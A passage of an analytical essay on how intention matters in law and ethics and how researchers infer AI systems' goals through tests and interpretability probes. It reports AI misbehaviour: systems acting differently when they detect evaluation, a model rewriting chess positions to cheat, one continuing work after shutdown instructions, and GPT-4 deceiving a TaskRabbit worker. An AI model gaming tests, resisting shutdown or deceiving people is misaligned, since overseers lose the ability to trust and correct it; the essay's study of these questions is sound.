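With about 32 people per society, we shouldn't make too much of any one community's result. A result that shows no effect of intent can also be interpreted in more than one way. In some Pacific societies, people consider it improper to speculate about others' reasons, so participants may have had views about the culprit's mind that they chose not to share. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found something similar in Madagascar. People there expect incest to bring catastrophe even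 if the couple didn't know they were related, and the whole community has to repair the damage. They understand that the couple might be innocent, even though intention seems not to matter to them. According to Astuti and Bloch, they are thinking about two separate questions, who is to blame and what such an act would do to society.

None of this settles how much intention ought to matter, because everyone could give it the same weight and still be wrong. The experiments are more useful for checking arguments that rely on what most people think. Philosophers on both sides of the debate about double effect appeal to intuitions about trolleys and bombers, and anyone who offers such an intuition as evidence should worry if people brought up elsewhere might not share it.

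Kupfer and colleagues think the weight given to intention varies because people work out someone's intentions when doing so is likely to be worth the effort. If you can choose whom to work with, you want to know whether a person who let you down is likely to do it again, and their intention is a good clue. Knowing your relatives' intentions is less useful if you are stuck with them whatever they do. It may then be enough to punish harm whether or not it was intended, so that people take more care.

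If this is right, we care about intentions partly because they help us predict behaviour. Scanlon thinks intentions often bear on permissibility in the same way. But the reason a habit evolved needn't be what we have in mind when we follow it. For example, a woman can resent an insult from a dying man without worrying about how he will behave in future.

### Five ways to shoot a hunting partner

Young and Saxe (2011) use the example of a hunter who fires at a bird and hits his hunting partner. People generally forgive him, and any legal penalty is small, but they think he deserves punishment if he aimed at his partner. Criminal lawyers make finer distinctions between these two cases. The best-known scheme is in the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures. It has four grades of culpability, and strict liability is a fifth possibility.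 Suppose in each case that the partner dies.

| Grade | The hunter's state of mind | Offence under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | He wants his partner dead and aims at him | Murder |
| Knowledge | He only wants the bird, but it is right in front of his partner's face and he is practically certain the shot will kill him | Murder |
| Recklessness | He knows his partner may well be behind the hedge, and fires into it anyway | Usually manslaughter |
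| Negligence | It doesn't occur to him that his partner may be behind the hedge, though it would have occurred to any reasonable hunter | Negligent homicide |
| Strict liability | He took every precaution, but his partner had wandered off without telling him | None, unless a special law makes it an offence to shoot anyone for any reason |

The first two hunters commit the same offence, although one intends the death and the other merely foresees it. So the distinction that matters most to defenders of double effect doesn't affect the charge here. Motive in the ordinary sense usually doesn't affect it either. If the first hunter shot his terminally ill partner out of pity, he still killed him on purpose, though a judge might take the pity into account in sentencing.

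Negligence is unusual on the list because the court compares what the hunter did with what a reasonable person would have done, and doesn't need to find that he had any particular thought. Civil courts use the same kind of standard in most accident cases, and can apply it strictly. Kupfer and colleagues cite an English case in which the court held a learner driver to the standard of a qualified one.

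### Why a court might not ask

A legal system that ignores mental states will sometimes penalise people who did nothing wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the police catch 100 shopkeepers selling alcohol to children. Sixty knew the customer was too young, and the other forty made an honest mistake. If prosecutors have to prove knowledge, they may succeed in only fifteen cases, because the other shopkeepers can say the customer looked eighteen. Forty-five guilty shopkeepers then go free. Under strict liability, all 100 pay the fine, including the forty who made an honest mistake.

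Whether strict liability is worth it depends largely on the penalty. Most people could accept an occasional undeserved fine if it kept alcohol away from children, but few would accept ten undeserved years in prison. The law broadly follows this pattern. Kupfer and colleagues report that the law more often requires proof of a mental state when the consequences for the accused are severe, and that some strict traffic and building rules have been defended on the grounds that the fines are low and evidence about mental states is expensive to collect. One exception is felony murder in the United States, which can involve strict liability for a very serious crime.

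Strict liability also gives people a reason to take care, and to find out about risks they might prefer not to know about. Many British and American jurisdictions once did not hold a dog's owner liable the first time the dog bit someone, because he supposedly had no way of knowing that it was dangerous. Under that rule, an owner who suspected that his dog was vicious had some reason not to find out. Many places now hold the owner liable from the first bite. Lawmakers have taken a similar approach to dangerous animals, nuclear plants and defective products, where one party is much better placed than the victims to prevent the harm.

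### AI agents in court

All of these reasons apply at least as strongly to AI systems, whose states of mind, if they have any, are even harder to prove. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should judge AI agents by objective standards of conduct. Their premise is that AI programs have no intentions. A rule that makes liability depend on intention may therefore never apply to harm done by a program, even when the program does just what a malicious person would have done.

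Ayres and Balkin would hold the people and companies who design and use such programs responsible for failing to take reasonable care. They would also allow courts to treat a program as if it intended the foreseeable results of its actions. Their main reason is that nobody should be able to reduce his duty of care by replacing a human agent with a machine. A farmer who replaces his gamekeeper with a drone that shoots pigeons should owe people walking past his hedge no less care than before.

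Dennett would probably reject the premise that no program has intentions, since he thinks a chess computer's behaviour is enough for it to have beliefs and desires. But the argument for the proposal would also apply to a program that had intentions. Courts stopped asking about intent for dog owners and shopkeepers, who certainly have minds, because intent was hard to prove and someone was in a good position to prevent the harm.

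Judging an act without considering intention works less well when the intention is what makes the act an offence. In financial markets, traders often place orders and later cancel them, which is allowed. But in the United States it is illegal to place an order while intending to cancel it before anyone accepts it. This practice, called spoofing, can mislead others about demand. A rule against cancelling orders would stop a great deal of honest trading. And a trading program instructed only to make money might start spoofing without its owner wanting or expecting it.

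In *Definitions of Intent Suitable for Algorithms*, Hal Ashton argues that without a definition of intent that applies to algorithms, nobody can tell a program not to commit such offences or establish that it has committed one. Roughly, he says an algorithm directly intends a result if it could have acted differently, can foresee that its action may cause the result, and aims at the result. He gives a separate definition for side effects that the algorithm foresees but doesn't aim at.

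The third condition is the difficult one. We might test it by running the trading program in a simulated market where its orders had no effect on prices. If it stopped placing the orders it usually cancels, that would suggest it had been placing them to move prices. This is useful evidence, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't infer an agent's aims from its behaviour without assumptions about how it chooses. Courts make such assumptions about human defendants without much trouble because jurors are human too, but they have less reason to be confident about a program.

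The two proposals conflict less than they appear to. Ayres and Balkin mainly ask who should be responsible when a program does harm, while Ashton mainly asks what counts as an offence. A regulator could use Ashton's definition to decide whether a program had been spoofing, then Ayres and Balkin's standard to decide whether its owner should have prevented it.

Recent law has been closer to Ayres and Balkin's view. California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it, so the law doesn't impose strict liability. It also doesn't address whether AI systems have intentions.

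A Georgia court had already considered the company's state of mind instead of the program's in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host, Mark Walters, had been accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because Walters had not shown that the company was negligent, or that it knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility.

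## What behavioural tests can show about an AI system's goals

A court deciding whether an AI company took reasonable care may well want to know how the company tested its system before release. Such tests show what the system does in situations the testers chose. The developers also want to know what goal the system is pursuing, if any, because that affects what it will do in situations nobody has tried. They can't assume that it is pursuing what they rewarded.

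### What training rewards and what a system learns

Developers choose a score, and a training algorithm adjusts a neural network's internal numbers until its outputs score well, so nobody writes out the rules the network follows. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes such a system's purpose from what it is trying to do, if it is trying to do anything. A designer shapes a bottle cap to keep water in, but the cap isn't trying to do this. The paper calls a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. The completed tables for tic-tac-toe would not count, however well they played.

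If training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues distinguish several objectives:

- The base objective is the score by which the training algorithm chooses between networks.
- The mesa-objective is what the network uses to choose between its own outputs. (*Mesa* comes from the Greek for "below".)
- The behavioural objective is what an observer would infer from the network's behaviour by a perfect version of inverse reinforcement learning.

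Training rewards the network for its outputs, so a mesa-objective that differs from the base objective can persist if it leads to the same outputs. Suppose developers reward a network for reaching doors in a maze, and all the doors are red. A network that seeks red things will score as well as one that seeks doors. They will behave differently only in a maze with blue doors, or with red objects that aren't doors.

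In 2019 this was mostly theory. Hubinger and colleagues said that the conditions under which training produces optimisers were very poorly understood. A network may also have no separate part that we could call its objective. Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), contrasts "clean" goal-directedness, where a goal is distinct from the machinery for pursuing it, with a "messy" kind that emerges from a tangle of habits and impulses. He thinks people are somewhere in between. He also describes a cautious position on which we claim only that a network gets high reward in training, and nothing about what it will do elsewhere. This position is coherent, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether to release the network.

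### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example of a system learning the wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. Only the coin earned a reward. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills on the new levels but didn't use them to pursue the coin.

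Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or just running right. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through every time.

But the agent also had a component called a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect and helps to train the component that chooses moves. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was beside the wall, and the coin had no noticeable effect on them. A search for a single goal inside this agent would therefore have found two candidates, neither of which was the coin.

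In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze where the reward was a yellow diagonal line. When they later offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it usually went for the gem. Training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered. The researchers say this is misgeneralisation only if the agent was supposed to collect lines.

The CoinRun researchers also say they have not shown that a network contains an optimiser. The agent may just have learned to press right and jump over things. So the experiment confirms that an agent can score well in training and behave wrongly elsewhere, but not that an objective represented inside the network is the cause.

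Later work suggests that the agent's failure is harder to notice and easier to prevent than it first seemed. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels where the coin could be anywhere. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who saw only the first figure might have concluded that the agent usually cared about coins.

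Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to prevent the failure.

This remedy works when developers can think of the wrong goal and build situations that distinguish it from the right one. Developers of a question-answering system may want honesty but reward whatever an evaluator judges to be honest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that the system may learn to imitate the evaluator instead of being honest, even if the evaluator was always right during training. To distinguish honesty from imitation, developers would need questions that they can answer correctly but the evaluator gets wrong.

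### Systems that pass the same tests

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks what passing a test can show about how a system would behave in general. He uses three main definitions:

- An evaluation regime *E* is a finite testing procedure, such as a fixed set of questions. It determines a finite set H<sub>E</sub> of exchanges that the testers can observe.
- A system is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on some signal *Z* that carries information about the regime. In symbols, I(Z; E) > 0, where I is mutual information, which is zero only if knowing one thing tells us nothing about the other.
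- Two hypotheses about a system, θ and θ′, are behaviourally equivalent under *E* if they give every possible set of test results *D* the same probability: P<sub>θ</sub>(D) = P<sub>θ′</sub>(D).

A hypothesis here describes all of the system's behaviour, including how it responds to signals like *Z*. The theorem has three assumptions: the testers observe only the exchanges in H<sub>E</sub>, a system's behaviour can depend on *Z*, and at least two hypotheses agree about everything in H<sub>E</sub> but disagree about something outside it. Under these assumptions, no test under *E* can show which of the two hypotheses is true, because the probability of any exchange depends only on what the testers do and how the system responds, and both hypotheses predict the same responses in H<sub>E</sub>.

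The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that two such hypotheses exist. That assumption could hold for a tic-tac-toe table with one bad entry that nobody checked, a case that doesn't involve evaluation awareness. Evaluation awareness matters because it explains why further testing might not help. Enough random games would expose the bad entry, but if a fault appears only when some feature common to all the tests is absent, running more of the same tests will never reveal it.

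Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that have to avoid lava. Every test layout has visible guardrails, but only half of the layouts in ordinary use do. One agent is always careful, while the other takes a risky short cut when there are few guardrails. In the tests, the careful agent fails 0.009 per cent of the time and the other 0.008 per cent. In ordinary use, their failure rates are 0.024 and 48 per cent. The second agent needn't understand that it is being tested, since it only has to respond to guardrails. Santos-Grueiro also built a small language model to show that such a case can exist.

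He denies that his result makes testing useless or benchmarks invalid. He also denies that a well-behaved system must be deceiving anyone. His result leaves room for better evidence, because his two hypotheses predict different behaviour somewhere, unlike the tea-lover and the tea-hater, who would always behave identically. Testers might find a situation where the predictions differ, or look inside the system.

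### After a hundred passes

The theorem tells us that some hypotheses survive every test, but not how seriously to take them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer starts with these beliefs about a new system:

- There is a 94 per cent chance that it is sound and will pass every test.
- There is a 5 per cent chance that it is openly faulty and will fail each test with probability 0.1.
- There is a 1 per cent chance that it is faulty only outside tests, so it will pass them all.

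If the tests are independent, an openly faulty system has only a 0.9<sup>100</sup> chance of passing a hundred of them, or about 1 in 38,000. After a hundred passes,

P(faulty only outside tests | 100 passes) = 0.01 / (0.94 + 0.05 × 0.9<sup>100</sup> + 0.01) ≈ 1.05%

| Tests passed | Sound | Openly faulty | Faulty only outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 1.8% | 1.03% |
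| 100 | 98.9% | 0.0001% | 1.05% |
| 1,000 | 98.9% | practically 0 | 1.05% |

The tests have been very useful, because the total chance of a fault has fallen from 6 per cent to about 1 per cent. But the chance of a fault that appears only outside tests has risen slightly, because ruling out open faults makes every remaining possibility more likely. A sound system is still 94 times as likely as one with a hidden fault, as it was before the tests. A more worried developer who started with a 20 per cent chance of a hidden fault and a 75 per cent chance of a sound system would end with a 21 per cent chance of a hidden fault. Further passes would not bring the two developers any closer to agreement.

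This depends on the hidden fault never showing in a test. If it showed in one test in a hundred, the probability that the system has it would fall to 0.39 per cent after a hundred passes and 0.007 per cent after five hundred. So it matters a great deal how reliably real systems can detect tests and whether they behave differently when they do.

### Whether AI systems recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well twelve language models could tell tests from ordinary use. Each model read records of conversations and tasks and answered questions such as whether the aim was to get something done or to measure the model's performance. The main score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen piece of ordinary use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored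 between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors.

Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study with scores of up to 0.83, but it used different records and questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Such differences can matter. In Li and colleagues' own data, which model had produced a record of ordinary use explained about 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like other models judged it to be.

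Some researchers use "evaluation awareness" to mean the ability to recognise a test when asked. A model could have this ability and still behave the same way whether or not it is being tested. The evidence about whether models act on it is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of twenty-five models showed a gap of more than 1 per cent in how often they complied with requests. It also cites one in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress such remarks, the model became more likely to misbehave in some cases.

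Counting these remarks gives only a minimum for how often a model recognises a test, because it may do so without mentioning it. The remarks can still be common enough to undermine an assessment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether one leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

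Recognising a test could also make a system behave worse. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences. Many people who would never steal a car do so in video games. A bad test result can therefore also mislead us about how a system behaves in ordinary use.

### What counts as evidence of a motive

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, argue that researchers have been too quick to attribute sinister motives to AI systems. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, but her trainers hadn't worked out how often such an apt combination would turn up by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every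 session with another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar problems in stories about AI. One popular story is that GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat it seldom mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In a study of models cheating at chess, the researchers' definition of a hack included unexpected moves because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but it could also have been playing badly. Summerfield and colleagues do accept the study's claim about one model, o3, which tried to rewrite the positions of the pieces in 74 per cent of its games.

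They also want better control conditions. In some experiments, researchers tell a model to complete a task at all costs and then tell it to shut down, and it sometimes carries on with the task. This could reflect a desire to survive or just the conflicting instructions. As a control, researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If it wavered just as often, conflicting instructions would explain both results, and we wouldn't need to assume a desire to survive.

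The earlier calculation shows why such a baseline matters. Suppose that even a sound system slips up on one test in a hundred. After a single failure, the probability that the system is openly faulty is

0.05 × 0.1 / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.94 × 0.01) ≈ 35%

so it is still more likely to be sound. (A system faulty only outside tests drops out, because we assumed it never fails one.) Ten failures in a hundred tests would leave almost no doubt that it was faulty. That is a good reason to count failures and not just describe the most striking one.

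Summerfield and colleagues also argue that a model's ability to sort records of tests from records of ordinary use doesn't justify saying that it "knows" it is being tested. A program that sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors. The objection to the word "knows" is fair, but it doesn't affect Santos-Grueiro's theorem, which requires only that behaviour depend on some sign of a test.

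They also compare an AI system to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly and is gentle offstage. The comparison is a good reason not to infer a lasting goal from one contrived scenario. It is less reassuring about a system that can send emails or move money, because if the system adopts the role of a criminal while doing real work, its victims lose money.

Summerfield and colleagues were criticising studies available by mid-2025, and they say the risks should be taken seriously. They reject the suggestion that we should accept weaker evidence because the consequences could be catastrophic. They are right that the size of a disaster doesn't make it more likely, but precautions against a larger disaster are worthwhile at a lower probability. A developer could therefore reasonably guard against a 1 per cent chance of a serious hidden fault without any evidence that the fault exists.

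### Acting on the results

A developer can often act on a failed test without knowing why the model failed. Suppose a company about to release a model finds in its own tests that the model sometimes takes unauthorised actions. The model might be pursuing a goal of its own, misunderstanding its instructions or treating the tests as a game. The company would need to know which of these is happening to fix the problem, but any of them could be a good reason to delay the release.

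Tests can also put an upper limit on how often a system is likely to fail. If it passes a hundred independent tests, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than about 3 per cent of situations like those in the tests, because a system that failed more often would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. To lower the limit to 0.1 per cent, it would have to pass about 3,000 tests without failing. We can calculate this without knowing the system's goal, but the result applies to ordinary use only if the system behaves there as it does in the tests.

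We can be more confident of that when the system has little to go on in telling the two apart. Santos-Grueiro proves that the probability of any action can differ between testing and use by at most

√(2 × I(Z; R))

where *Z* is everything the system can observe and *R* is whether it is in a test or in use, with each equally likely. If the available signs would let it guess correctly only 55 per cent of the time, I is about 0.005 (using natural logarithms), and the difference can be at most about 10 percentage points. If it can always tell, the formula gives a limit above 100 per cent and so rules nothing out.

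Testers can therefore learn more by making their tests resemble ordinary use, for example by basing them on tasks that real users have set. But they can't copy ordinary use completely, because a system in use may have access to real bank accounts or power stations, and testers have good reason not to give an untested system the same access.

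## Reading goals from inside an AI system

Testers who can't reproduce ordinary use can look for evidence inside the system instead. Developers can read every number in a neural network as it works, and can change those numbers to see what happens. Nobody can examine a person so thoroughly. If Alice the poker player were a short program, we could read her code to see whether she called to win the money or to flatter Bob. But a language model has billions of parameters and its numbers aren't labelled, so researchers first have to work out what they mean.

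### How a probe works

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen piece of information out of a network's internal activity. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) use truth as an example. Researchers feed a network sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and record its activity at one layer, which is one stage of its processing. They train the probe on these records, each labelled "true" or "false", without giving it the sentences. Then they test it on the activity from new sentences. If it labels those correctly, the activity must contain something that correlates with truth.

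The simplest probes are linear. They multiply each number in the activity by a weight, add up the results and turn the total into a probability:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)</sup>)

The *h*s are the numbers in the activity, and the probe learns the *w*s and *b* from the labelled examples. Suppose the activity consists of only two numbers, 1.5 and 0.5, and the probe has learned weights of 2 and −2, with *b* at zero. The total is then 2, and the probability is 88 per cent. More complicated probes can find patterns that no weighted sum would reveal. But a powerful probe may compute the answer from other information in the activity, even though the network never computed it.

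Even a simple probe may be detecting something other than what its label suggests. Experts believe most true sentences, so a probe that seems to detect truth may be detecting expert opinion. Friedman and Duede describe an early truth probe that was trained on affirmative sentences and failed on negated ones.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe found. A linguist can often tell from a woman's accent where she grew up, though her accent may play no part in her decisions. To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activity the probe reads and see whether the network behaves differently.

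Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment with the board game Othello. The researchers trained a network on sequences of moves without showing it a board. Using a probe, they could still tell from the network's activity which squares held black tiles and which held white ones. They then altered the activity that corresponded to a black tile on a particular square so that it corresponded to a white one, and the network chose moves that suited a white tile. This result is much better evidence that the network represents the board than the probe's accuracy alone, because it is evidence that the network uses the information the probe detected. Most philosophical theories of what a mental state represents appeal to the information the state carries, to how the system uses it, or to both.

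### A language model looking for a goal square

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined probes with behavioural tests in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They thought behaviour alone could mislead in two ways. An agent may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the skill, and an agent with a bad goal may behave well because doing so is useful to it.

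In one experiment, GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, had to cross square grids to a goal square by the shortest route. The model received the whole grid as text, with one letter marking its own position and another marking the goal, and it reasoned in writing before each move. The grids were 7 to 15 squares across and ranged from empty spaces to mazes.

The model chose a best move 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. It also did worse when there were more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. If the model had merely preferred some directions to others, at least some of these changes should have affected its performance.

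The researchers then added a key and a locked door. When the door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Three-quarters of the moves that took it off a shortest route were towards the key. Another grid had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up that key about two-thirds of the time.

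Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that the instruction to reach the goal didn't always override this association. That may be right, but the instructions also explained in detail how to pick up keys and open doors. It would help to repeat the experiment with a useless lamp, described at the same length in the instructions. If the model collected lamps too, we would have less reason to think that it collected keys because of an association learned in training.

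The researchers tested what information about the grid was present in the model's activity by training a probe to predict what was in a square from that activity and the square's coordinates. A non-linear probe was right about 70 per cent of the time, and up to 76 per cent on grids 11 squares across, where a linear probe was right 39 per cent of the time. The non-linear probe usually labelled the agent's and the goal's squares correctly, but it also gave those labels to neighbouring squares. Its top prediction for either position was on average less than two steps away, even on the largest grids. It was much worse at locating walls.

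Other probes were meant to read the model's next ten moves and the distance to the goal. Reasoning made some of this information easier to read and some harder.

| What the probe read | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of each square | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Distance to the goal | wrong by 3.2 steps on average | wrong by 2.7 steps on average |
| Next move | 42% correct | 66% correct |

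The probe also predicted the next five moves exactly in 7.3 per cent of cases before the model reasoned, more often than it did afterwards. Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that the model starts with a rough map and plan, then concentrates on its next step.

The paper compares the 7.3 per cent with random guessing, which would get five moves right only 0.25<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.1 per cent, of the time. This is an easy standard to beat, because an agent crossing a grid often moves several times in the same direction. If a tenth of all routes began with five identical moves, someone who picked a direction at random and repeated it five times would be right 2.5 per cent of the time. The probe still beats that, but by much less.

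### Whether the map explains the mistakes

Arghal and colleagues also used the probes to explain the model's mistakes. If the model's internal map put the goal in the wrong place, a wrong move might still have been a sensible way to pursue the goal. They therefore worked out the best moves on the map that the probe had read from the model's activity. On average, 58 per cent of the model's mistakes were correct moves on that map. They conclude that many of its failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

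The idea is sensible, but there are reasons to doubt the figure. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, so a mistake may fit an inaccurate map by luck. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than they fitted the map (about 87 per cent against 82.5). When a move was wrong on the map, it was usually right on the real grid. The model must therefore have had information that the probe missed, and the probe probably caused some of the map's errors.

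The researchers also tried to show that the model used the information. They took pairs of grids that called for different moves because the agent or the goal had been moved, and copied activity from one run into the other. In 456 attempts, copying activity at a single layer never changed the model's move. The move did change when they copied activity at every layer, at least at some points in the text, but when those points are the description of the grid, this is much like showing the model the other grid. The information may be spread across layers, as they suggest. They acknowledge that they have not yet shown that what the probes read affects what the model does.

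Arghal and colleagues conclude that understanding an agent's goals requires looking inside it as well as observing its behaviour. Their results give this some support, because a good enough map would help us tell ignorance from indifference. But the probes showed where the goal square was, not whether the model was trying to reach it. A model told to avoid that square would have needed to represent its position just as much. The probes also had no category for keys, so the only sign that the model might have a goal it wasn't supposed to have came from its behaviour.

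### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers's proposal centres on the difference between knowing where something is and wanting to go there. He thinks we need to know more than which concepts are active in a network. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the network might be representing an instruction to kill people or an instruction not to. Even when we have found the whole thought, we still need to know whether it is a belief or a goal. A system might represent an earthquake because it believes one has happened or because it aims to cause one.

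Chalmers proposes that researchers try to build a "thought logging" system, which would take a full description of how an AI system works and list its beliefs, goals and probabilities as they change. For a chess program, the log might begin with the goal of winning. It might then record a judgement that a certain queen move has an 80 per cent chance of winning, followed by the goal of making that move. Ideally the log would also include the system's reasons for each entry and the mechanism behind it.

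In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis asked a similar question about a man called Karl. Given all the physical facts about him, how could we work out what he believes and wants? Donald Davidson had earlier asked how to do this from behaviour alone. Lewis's version was only a thought experiment, because nobody has all the physical facts about a person. But researchers have nearly all the corresponding facts about a neural network's computations.

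Researchers don't yet have a method for reading goals from a network's internals. They can train a probe for the tiles on a board because they can label each example by checking the board. To train one for goals in the same way, they would need networks whose goals they already knew. They could try to create some by rewarding networks for pursuing chosen goals, but a network may not learn the goal its developers reward, as the agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun shows.

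Sparse autoencoders don't need labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that redescribes the first network's activity as a very long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers applied one to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. Another feature was active when the model was sycophantic. Chalmers points out that this doesn't show that the model had sycophancy as a goal, since people can flatter others without aiming to be flatterers or even thinking of it as flattery.

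Any method of reading goals from inside a system would need an account of what makes an internal state a desire. Chalmers suggests that a system wants an outcome roughly when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. He thinks a principle like this is probably part of what "belief" and "desire" mean. If so, Armstrong and Mindermann's example of an anti-rational agent who hates tea but acts to get it is ruled out by definition, because someone who knowingly does whatever will get her tea counts as wanting it.

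Someone who cares only about prediction may not need a thought log. Chalmers accepts that we could in principle predict everything a system does from a description of its algorithms, often better than from a description of its goals. But he argues that the algorithmic description may be too complicated for anyone to understand, may not capture general patterns, and won't show us the system's reasons.

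### The argument that interpretation needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede doubt that looking inside a language model can tell us what it believes or wants unless we also study its behaviour in many settings. We can set out their argument like this:

1. To show that an internal state is a belief or a desire, we have to rule out other states that resemble it.
2. What distinguishes these states is how they respond when circumstances change.
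3. Present methods of looking inside a model are too coarse, and examine states too much in isolation, to reveal those differences.
4. So we also have to observe how the model behaves across a wide range of circumstances.

The main example is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it for some purpose. A barrister may treat her client's innocence as settled throughout a trial without believing in it. If her brother asked whether to lend the client money, she might stop treating it as settled, even though she had heard no new evidence. A probe applied only to her preparation for the trial might not distinguish her from a barrister who believed her client was innocent.

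Friedman and Duede also discuss a study of a language model writing a rhyming couplet. While the model was preparing to end a line with one word, another possible rhyme also influenced what it wrote. The philosopher Williams took this as a sign that the model lacked the commitment that goes with a human intention. Friedman and Duede answer that people often carry out a plan while keeping an alternative open. If they are right, the finding alone doesn't show whether the model had an intention.

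The third step of the argument is the easiest to question. Researchers can use a probe in as many situations as they like, so they could raise the stakes while keeping the evidence the same and see whether an apparent belief disappears. If it did, that would be some evidence from inside the model that the apparent belief was only an acceptance. Friedman and Duede say that designing the data for such a test would be a research project in itself. That is a fair criticism of current work, but it is a reason to examine models in more varied situations rather than a specific reason to prefer behaviour.

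The Othello research provides a better reason to think that interpretation needs behaviour. To show that their network used its picture of the board, the researchers had to alter that picture and see the network's moves change. An internal state with no connection to what a system does is just a set of numbers that correlates with other things. But this isn't an objection to Chalmers, who already holds that what a state represents depends partly on how the system uses it. He disagrees with Friedman and Duede mainly about where most of the answers will come from.

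Friedman and Duede compare their approach to research on fish that sense objects through electric fields. Scientists had been applying electrical signals to a fish's whole body. When they watched fish hunting, they realised that signals from prey affect only a small area. They then applied signals to small areas and discovered a mechanism that filters those signals. The scientists learned which signals to test by studying behaviour, but they still had to look inside the fish to find the filter.

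Internal evidence is most useful when it lets us predict what we haven't yet observed. Suppose we turn a thermostat's dial in winter and watch how the heating responds. Once we know what the dial does, we can read it in August and predict when the heating will come on in January. Our prediction would be wrong if the manufacturer had added a second dial that takes over below freezing. Similarly, a probe that works in ordinary tests may fail in a new situation if the network represents things differently there.

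Friedman and Duede recognise that relying on behaviour has the same weakness, because what a model does in one setting may not carry over to another. They think researchers should proceed cautiously and draw limited conclusions. They also recommend severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis in question were false. If a fault appears only outside tests, a system with that fault could pass a hundred tests, so those tests would not be severe. A probe could provide a more severe test if it reliably detected the fault before the system acted on it, but researchers would need examples of such faults to know whether the probe was reliable.

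### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Some language models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning often mentions goals. Chalmers warns that it often misdescribes what led to the answer and is likely to leave out important beliefs and goals. He sees even less reason to trust it when it plays no part in producing the answer.

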